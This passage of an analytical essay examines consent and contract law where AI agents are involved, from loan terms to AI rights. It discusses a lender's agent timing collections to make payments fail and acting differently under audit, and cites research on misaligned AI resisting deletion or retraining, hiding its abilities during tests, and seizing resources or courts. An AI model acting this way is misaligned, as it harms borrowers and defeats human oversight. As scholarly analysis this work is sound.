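In the United States, the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, requires an ethics committee to approve most federally funded research on people. Under eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the committee must find that the researchers have minimised the risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. If the committee refuses, the researchers may not ask anyone to consent.

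The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also prohibits consent forms from releasing researchers from liability for negligence or making participants "waive or appear to waive" their legal rights. The word "appear" matters because even an invalid waiver might discourage an injured volunteer from suing.

Ordinary treatment doesn't need a committee's approval, because the doctor is supposed to recommend what is best for the patient. Researchers, however, may ask people to take on risk to advance research, as US agencies acknowledged in the Federal Register (2017). Tam and colleagues' review showed that many volunteers cannot judge that risk well. A committee can examine the study once, with expert help, on behalf of all the volunteers.

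A counterparty agent is more like a researcher than a doctor, because it serves an interest other than the customer's. But a committee could not review a new contract for every customer, so it would have to review the agent itself or the kinds of terms the agent may offer. Many US states similarly require insurers to submit policy forms to a regulator.

### Rules for AI agents

Lawmakers could prohibit agents from proposing the terms in the directive's annex to consumers, rather than only refusing to enforce those terms. The Common Rule similarly prohibits waivers in consent forms.

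The EU is considering a similar approach to sales methods. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission's proposal of 11 November would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It would also create a blacklist of designs, which the Commission could extend without new legislation, and allow fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) say further study is needed on whether the proposal would protect consumers well where AI agents are involved.

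Another option is to cap what a person can lose. Since 2015, British rules have stopped payday lenders from charging more in interest and fees than the amount borrowed. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, Busch (2026) suggests a softer limit that would require a personal agent to get its user's confirmation for purchases above a certain value. That would catch an agent's mistakes, but a persuasive seller might talk the user into confirming, while a legal cap would still limit the user's loss.

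The law could also make the firm prove that a deal was fair. Under the UK's *Consumer Credit Act 1974*, a lender must disprove a borrower's claim that their relationship is unfair. The court can consider the terms, how the lender used its rights, and anything else done on the lender's behalf. It can then reduce the debt or rewrite the agreement. The test covers what an agent did for the lender, so the borrower need not show that anyone at the firm knew about it. This avoids the problem raised by *Quoine v B2C2*.

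The court can also take account of a capability gap, because it must consider relevant facts about both sides. *Back to basics*, from the lenders' trade body CCTA, gives the example of two customers with the same agreement. One is a motor finance lawyer who reads it carefully, and the other doesn't read it at all. A court would be less likely to find unfairness in the lawyer's case.

Walker Morris' *High Court rejects customer’s ‘unfair relationship’ claim* (2019) reports a ruling that borrowers must prove the facts they allege, even though the lender must then prove that the relationship was fair.

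### One loan under each rule

Suppose a lender's agent negotiates a £2,000 loan with a British borrower, who will repay it in 12 monthly instalments. The figures are invented. The agreement is clear and she reads all of it, including three terms that will cost her money:

- She pays £340 in interest. The lender would have accepted £200, but its agent worked out that she would pay more.
- She pays £12 each time a payment fails, and a further £600 if three payments fail.
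- The lender may collect each payment on any day from the 1st to the 10th of the month. Its agent can see her bank balance and has learned to choose days when her account is nearly empty.

Three payments fail, so the loan costs her £340 + £36 + £600 = £976.

| Rule | What it does for her | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on listed terms | Removes the £600 charge | The interest and the collection dates |
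| Fairness test | Removes the £600 charge | The interest, and probably the collection dates |
| Reading unclear terms in her favour | Nothing, because the terms are clear | All three terms |
| Cap of £500 on interest and charges | Saves her £476 | Overcharging below the cap |
| Duty on the lender to prove fairness | Could reduce all three costs | Borrowers who never complain |
| Audit of many loans | Could expose the choice of dates and the extra interest | Does not by itself refund her |

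The fairness test may not help with the collection dates, because courts judge a term by the circumstances when the parties made the contract, and a ten-day window may have looked harmless then. The Consumer Credit Act suits this term better because it covers how the lender used its rights. Borrowers also use the Act to challenge interest rates, as Practical Law's *Attacks on Level of Interest Rate* (2019) notes. But only a borrower or guarantor can invoke these provisions. Once the £600 charge is gone, her remaining losses are £140 in extra interest and £36 in fees, which are hardly worth a lawsuit.

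She may also never suspect that the agent chose the dates to make her payments fail, but an audit could show it. Suppose a regulator makes the lender collect from a random 1,000 of its 10,000 borrowers on a fixed date, while the agent keeps choosing the dates for the other 9,000. If 3 percent of payments fail in the first group and 8 percent in the second, chance is not a plausible explanation. The agent's choice of dates would have caused about 5,400 extra failures in a year, costing borrowers nearly £65,000 in £12 fees alone. The regulator could also check the lender's records for differences in the rates paid by borrowers with equal credit risk.

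The regulator should also sample past loans without warning, because an agent that recognised an audit might behave better during it. The regulator would then need a law defining which differences are wrong. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban harmful personalised pricing based on profiling only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and the borrower is probably neither.

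Existing forms of collective lawsuit may also work poorly for contracts written by AI agents. The directive on unfair terms lets consumer organisations challenge terms "drawn up for general use", but an agent may word each borrower's contract differently. A law that let these organisations challenge the agent's overall pattern of behaviour would avoid this difficulty.

### A claim for abuse of contract

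A lender may profit from the £600 charge even if courts always strike it out. If it demands the charge from 1,000 borrowers and 50 of them win in court, it still keeps £570,000 from the 950 who pay.

Cherry (2026) argues in *Abuse of Contract* that firms keep using unenforceable terms because, if a court refuses to enforce one, the firm is no worse off than if it had left the term out. Studies she cites suggest that people feel bound by what they signed even when the firm misled them.

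Cherry's main example is Jeffrey Piccolo's lawsuit against Disney, which he filed after his wife died of an allergic reaction to a meal at a Disney resort in Florida. Disney argued that he had to go to arbitration because he had signed up for a free trial of its streaming service years earlier. It withdrew the argument in 2024 after a public outcry, but kept the arbitration clause in its terms.

Cherry proposes giving customers an unwaivable right to sue for "abuse of contract". She models this claim on abuse of process, the use of legal procedure for an improper purpose. In *Grainger v Hill* (1838), the English case that established abuse of process, creditors had a man jailed to make him hand over his ship's registration, to which they had no right. Under Cherry's proposal, a firm could owe damages if it used a clearly unenforceable term to scare customers into giving up their rights. In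 the loan example, the charge would remain profitable unless damages and legal costs exceeded £11,400 for each of the 50 successful borrowers.

The claim would be harder to bring if an AI agent had devised the term, because the people at the firm may have had no improper purpose and a new kind of term may not be clearly unenforceable. But if the firm let its agent keep using a term after a court had struck it down, a judge could reasonably infer an improper purpose.

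### Paternalism and freedom of contract

Rules that people cannot waive prevent some agreements that competent adults want to make. Cherry quotes the judge Curtis Karnow, who says that people are generally free to "buy a pig in the poke for a million dollars", though he doubts that many online terms are real agreements. Cherry also quotes a US appeals court that made an economic version of the objection in 2008, reasoning that in a competitive market, "onerous terms just lead to lower prices".

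For example, if 5 percent of borrowers incur the £600 charge, it brings in an average of £30 per loan. A lender that could no longer charge it might add £30 to everyone's interest, and a borrower who was sure to pay on time would be £30 worse off.

One reply is that customers can demand a lower price for a harsh term only if they notice it. Boyack's *Abuse of Contract* (2024; not Cherry's article of the same title) suggests that competition among firms with poorly informed customers may instead spread abusive terms. Even if the charge did lower the price, most borrowers with a 5 percent risk of incurring it would probably rather pay £30 for certain than risk owing £600 when already short of money.

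AI persuasion weakens the objection further. Part of the case for freedom of contract is that people usually agree to things that benefit them. If an agent can persuade customers to agree to almost anything, their agreement is much weaker evidence that they benefit. Letting them waive a protection wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent could persuade them to waive it.

The objection is stronger against caps. A plumber might sensibly pay £700 for a loan to repair her van, but a £500 cap could leave her with no loan. Lawmakers should therefore want better evidence of harm before capping what people pay than before banning a charge that few would knowingly choose.

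### Terms that no list foresaw

A capable agent could search for harmful terms that are not on any list of banned terms. The clause on collection dates might be one such term. Lawmakers could take months to ban it, and the agent could find a replacement the same day.

An open standard, such as the directive's "significant imbalance", can cover terms that nobody foresaw. Busch expects such standards to last, and expects detailed rules about button text and size to lose their value as agents trade directly through software. But a court applies a standard only after someone complains, and firms cannot be sure beforehand what it allows.

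Fixed rules are easier to apply, and software can enforce some of them. The European Law Institute suggests that personal agents could use a public database to refuse terms that courts have already declared unfair. Busch proposes building consumer rights into the technical protocols that agents use to trade. Neither proposal would block a new term until a court or regulator had addressed it.

An agent cannot evade a cap on total cost by rewording a clause, but the lender might still move its profit into something the cap doesn't cover, such as compulsory insurance sold with the loan. Regulators could go further and let agents offer small loans only on approved terms, with a fixed collection date. This would block harmful terms that nobody had foreseen. It would also block useful ones, such as a payment holiday for a seasonal worker, until the regulator approved them. The delay would matter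 little for small loans, where most borrowers need the same few terms, but much more for unusual contracts.

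## Agreements with AI systems that act for themselves

A regulator can insist on approved loan terms because a company is responsible for the lender's agent and courts have power over the company. If an AI system owned property and made contracts in its own name, no company would be responsible for it. If it became powerful enough, courts might have no power over it.

The law of consent could be easier to apply to ordinary deals if the AI itself were a party. If an AI were the insurer, for example, a customer would no longer have to prove what the humans behind it knew, so the problem raised by *Quoine v B2C2* would largely disappear. She would still need a court to accept that software can know something, and she would still have to collect the judgment. That could be difficult, because an AI that can copy itself might move its money to a copy before the case ended.

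The best-developed argument for letting AI systems contract for themselves, however, is about preventing violence between humans and AI.

### Trade as an alternative to conflict

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose giving some future AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them. They have in mind systems of roughly human ability that plan far ahead and are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals humans do not want. Under current law such a system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it, so it would have a reason to resist. Because governments would side with the owner, it would also have a reason to disempower humans in general, and humans who foresaw this would have a reason to strike first.

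Salib and Goldstein turn this into a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. So each side attacks and gets 1,000, although both would do better if neither attacked.

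Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with some payoffs. Suppose humans kept the AI running and made it work for them. The AI would have to receive more than 1,000 to prefer this to fighting, and humans would have to keep more than 3,000 to prefer it to leaving the AI alone. Humans can satisfy both conditions if they start with 5,000, but not if they start with 3,999.

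The two sides also cannot rely on a contract not to fight. If the AI broke it by destroying or permanently disempowering humans, no court would remain to enforce it, and there might be no one left to bring a case.

Courts can enforce small trades, though. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could order either side to pay damages for breaking the deal. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade gives each side a payoff of 3. A successful attack gives 5,000 but ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained by attacking. Even then, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, as a sign that humans mean to cooperate.

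Their calculation gives distant trades the same value as immediate ones. They say discounting future gains would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this holds only for very patient parties. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000. With these payoffs, trade beats a successful attack only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade.

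Contracts with AI systems mean little if the systems have no right to sue for harm. Salib and Goldstein point out that if humans were free to destroy AI systems, human offers would resemble threats more than bargains. An AI that signed a contract to avoid deletion would have the kind of complaint that humans bring under the law of duress.

Lasting peace also requires humans to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI might likewise pay humans to maintain its computers, even if it could do the job better, to save its scarce computing power for more valuable work. But this reasoning fails if the AI's scarce resource is energy, which humans need to stay alive. The AI would then have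 an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

### When AI is much more powerful than humans

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for an AI that could defeat humans with almost no loss to itself and had nothing to gain from trading with them. If the first systems that humans consider for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." They think this would be true only of an extremely powerful AI, but they accept that a weaker system could use its new rights to become that powerful, by buying computing power, weapons or political influence. They would therefore attach duties to the rights, such as a duty not to improve its own abilities without human oversight, and punish breaches severely.

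They focus on preventing violence and do not examine whether the terms that humans accept would be fair. They apply the rule that lets children cancel contracts to AI systems that still lack the judgment to bargain well, not to humans who bargain with a more capable AI.

Another of their examples shows why fairness is a separate problem. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. War is then worth 40 percent to each side, and both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more. If the AI instead has a 95 percent chance of winning, war is worth 76 percent to the AI and 4 percent to humans. Both would then do better under a peaceful division that gives humans 5 percent and the AI 95 percent than they would by fighting.

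### Better than no deal, worse than before AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models this problem. As in the law of duress, much depends on the baseline against which an agreement is judged. Humans could compare it with their lives before AI or with what would happen if talks failed. Bargaining protects them only from doing worse than they would if talks failed.

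In the model, humans receive a share *x* of all resources, and their welfare is 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *x* and *s* were both 1, so human welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. If AI doubles *s* to 2, humans can reach the same welfare with half of all resources, because *sx* is still 2 × 0.5 = 1.

Now suppose that failed talks would leave humans with half their old welfare, or 0.316. Solving 1 − e^(−2*x*) = 0.316 gives *x* ≈ 0.19, so they would do better to accept any share above about 19 percent of resources, even though they need 50 percent to match their old position. With a 30 percent share, for instance, their welfare would be 0.451, which is 43 percent higher than if talks had failed but 29 percent lower than before AI.

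Even without a war, failed talks could leave humans poorer if AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. But Mohseni accepts that if an AI could get what it wanted without taking anything humans had, humans could refuse its offers and be no worse off than before.

An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them resources only if they have leverage, which depends on how much it needs them and how much damage they could do if talks failed. Suppose human cooperation accounts for 20 percent of what the AI can produce, and humans could destroy another 10 percent. The AI would then give up at most 30 percent of resources, less than the half that humans need.

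Humans with enough leverage could get a good deal from an AI, but it isn't guaranteed, because the AI may also be the better bargainer. Mohseni tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. In 62.3 percent of them, some division would have left both sides better off than they would be without each other, even if the AI cared nothing for humans. The bargain they reached left both better off in only 36.8 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not forecasts.

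Once humans have no leverage left, they can regain their old welfare only if the AI's own goals give weight to human welfare. On a scale from 0 (no concern for humans) to 1 (concern for nothing else), an AI that dominated the bargaining in the example would need a weight above 0.93 if it could produce 10 units of what it wants from all resources. If it could produce 1,000 units, it would need a weight above 0.999, because it would give up more of what it wants for each unit of resources left to humans. The exact numbers depend on how one measures each side's gains. The increase also depends on the AI always having a use for more resources and on its productivity growing faster than humans' does. If both grew at the same rate, the required weight would stay at 0.93.

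### Whether law and trade could protect humans

Many people keep property they are not powerful enough to defend. Salib and Goldstein observe that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who cannot vote, and that few governments tax such people so heavily that their rights become worthless. A law that all parties accept might protect humans in the same way. Mohseni describes a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson under which humans could live on income from what they own, whatever the AI systems valued.

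Barnett's essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) supports this more hopeful view. As Mohseni reports the argument, an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Satisfying people who want only a good standard of living would take few resources, so an AI with limited goals would gain little by taking what they have.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that even a greedy AI might restrain itself. If people could move from one AI's territory to another's, an AI that took too much would lose them. If they could not leave, an AI with a long-term interest in their output would leave them enough to keep them working. Even if it had no such interest, people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive unless the AI paid them in advance. People are worse off in each case than in the one before. These arguments give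 more reason to expect that humans would survive than that they would consent, since people who cannot leave have little choice about what the AI takes.

Thompson's argument also relies on humans producing something that the AI wants. Competition between AI systems can raise what humans earn, but by Mohseni's calculation only up to the value that humans add, which falls to zero once the AI systems can do everything themselves. Similarly, most of America's horses and mules disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though they hadn't become more expensive to feed.

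The law can protect a weaker party only if the stronger party can't or won't overturn it. Mohseni replies that legal rights last while an AI gains more from trade than from breaking the rules, or while the consequences of breaking them are bad enough for it. Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning also suggests this, since they say that neither side can credibly promise not to capture the courts. If the law outlasted human power, something would still have to enforce it, perhaps another AI or a constraint built into the AI itself. Humans would then depend on how well that other AI or constraint had been designed. Barnett's case is therefore strongest for an AI with limited goals, which would have little to gain from overturning the law.

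An AI might also change the law without breaking it. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts, and to help write, interpret and enforce the law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American federal judges have already used it to research and draft opinions. An agent that influences the rules that apply to it could make them more lenient. AI-written laws might also change too quickly for people to follow, or require precautions that no human could take.

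This matters for consent because the general law fills in whatever a contract leaves out, so someone might understand every word she signs and still not know everything she has agreed to. Kolt warns that giving AI systems broad legal rights could backfire, much as the legal recognition of corporations created powerful organizations that shaped the law for their own ends.

### What ordinary consent would lose

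As long as human courts still worked, a person could challenge a contract with an AI much as she would challenge one with a company. This safeguard would be weaker if the judge were also an AI. Kolt notes that agents that write laws and agents that decide cases may run on the same underlying model and share its biases. If the AI that sold her the contract also ran on that model, the judge might accept its reasoning because of the biases they share.

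An independent adviser would face the same difficulty, as well as the regress of advisers discussed earlier. People might also not know how capable the AI was. Mohseni shows that if humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI could gain by hiding its abilities during tests, whether or not it cared about humans. If it did hide them, a person deciding how much advice she needed would be relying on misleading test results.

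Courts would also struggle with cases where refusing is nearly as bad as accepting. If an AI threatened to seize people's land unless they signed, that would clearly be duress, but if it lawfully outbid them for land until they had to accept its terms, English courts would probably not find duress. The Canadian test of unconscionability fits better, but even that requires a court that can make the AI give something back.

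### Agreements that nobody could undo

Consent can be valid even if its results are permanent. A kidney donor cannot get her kidney back, but she can still sue if the surgeon lied to her. A country that hands its electricity grid to an AI may have no such recourse if it wants the grid back 20 years later. The engineers who once ran the grid may have retired, and the country may be unable to fight without power. A time limit would make the agreement safer only if someone could still enforce it.

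A right to cancel could also undermine the peace the contracts are meant to secure. Salib and Goldstein's proposal depends on AI systems believing that humans will keep respecting AI rights. If humans could cancel whenever they regretted a deal, an AI might have reason to attack before they cancelled. But without a right to cancel, humans would be stuck with terms they might have misunderstood.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that granting AI systems rights could create a point of no return, but consider the risk small. If the systems did something terrifying, such as a failed attempt to seize power, they expect humans to unite and override the rights. This is plausible for a sudden disaster but much less so for a gradual decline. If humans' share of resources shrank by 1 percent a year, they would have lost about 39 percent of it after 50 years without any single event to unite them.

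Timing therefore matters a great deal. In another part of Mohseni's work, humans can stop AI development while they still have leverage, and will do so if they expect a worse deal later. In one computed example, with an AI that cared nothing for humans, humans stopped development in 65 percent of the situations considered, even though a later deal could have benefited both sides. The AI could prevent this by binding itself in advance to give humans a good share later.

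Mohseni recommends making such commitments early, while humans can still say no. Their consent would also be most meaningful then, because they could refuse without disaster. However, they would know less about their future needs, and the commitment would have to bind an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it. A long agreement with fixed minimum shares and regular chances to negotiate larger ones would reduce the problem of unknown needs, but not the problem of enforcement.

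### Who could agree for everyone

Individual contracts would not amount to the consent of humanity, even if every one were valid. Suppose an AI needs 100 technicians and would pay up to $500,000 a year for each. If 1,000 people can do the job and would otherwise earn $50,000, they will bid their pay down towards $50,000. If they negotiated together, they could demand far more. Mohseni proves a version of this for groups. If an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, no group gets more than it would have had without a deal. Each person may therefore sign willingly without humanity using its collective bargaining power.

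Contracts with these AI systems can also hurt people who didn't sign them. If enough farmers sell their land for data centres, everyone else pays more for food. Each farmer can consent to selling her own land, but she can't consent to higher food bills on her neighbours' behalf.

A government could bargain for its whole population, and elections give governments authority to make decisions that many citizens oppose. But whoever controls what the AI needs may not share most people's interests. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the AI's computing and supply chain. Even if the AI gives human welfare no weight, this elite stays better off than before AI until the AI is more than 92 percent independent of what the elite controls. When the AI is only 50 percent independent, the rest of the population stays better off only if the AI gives human welfare a weight of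 at least 0.81. Mohseni gets this gap by assuming that the rest have less bargaining power and more to lose if talks fail. If those assumptions are right, a deal could suit the companies or countries that make the chips and leave most people worse off.

A referendum would give everyone a say, but the AI could campaign in it. Holding two votes several months apart would help if the AI stopped campaigning between them and the effects of its persuasion faded as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. No vote could include people not yet born, although a permanent agreement would bind them for the longest. A court could appoint someone to represent them, as courts do for young children, but that person could only guess what they would want. The agreement could instead expire every 25 years unless the people then alive renewed it, though they would have a real choice only if they could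 still manage without the AI.
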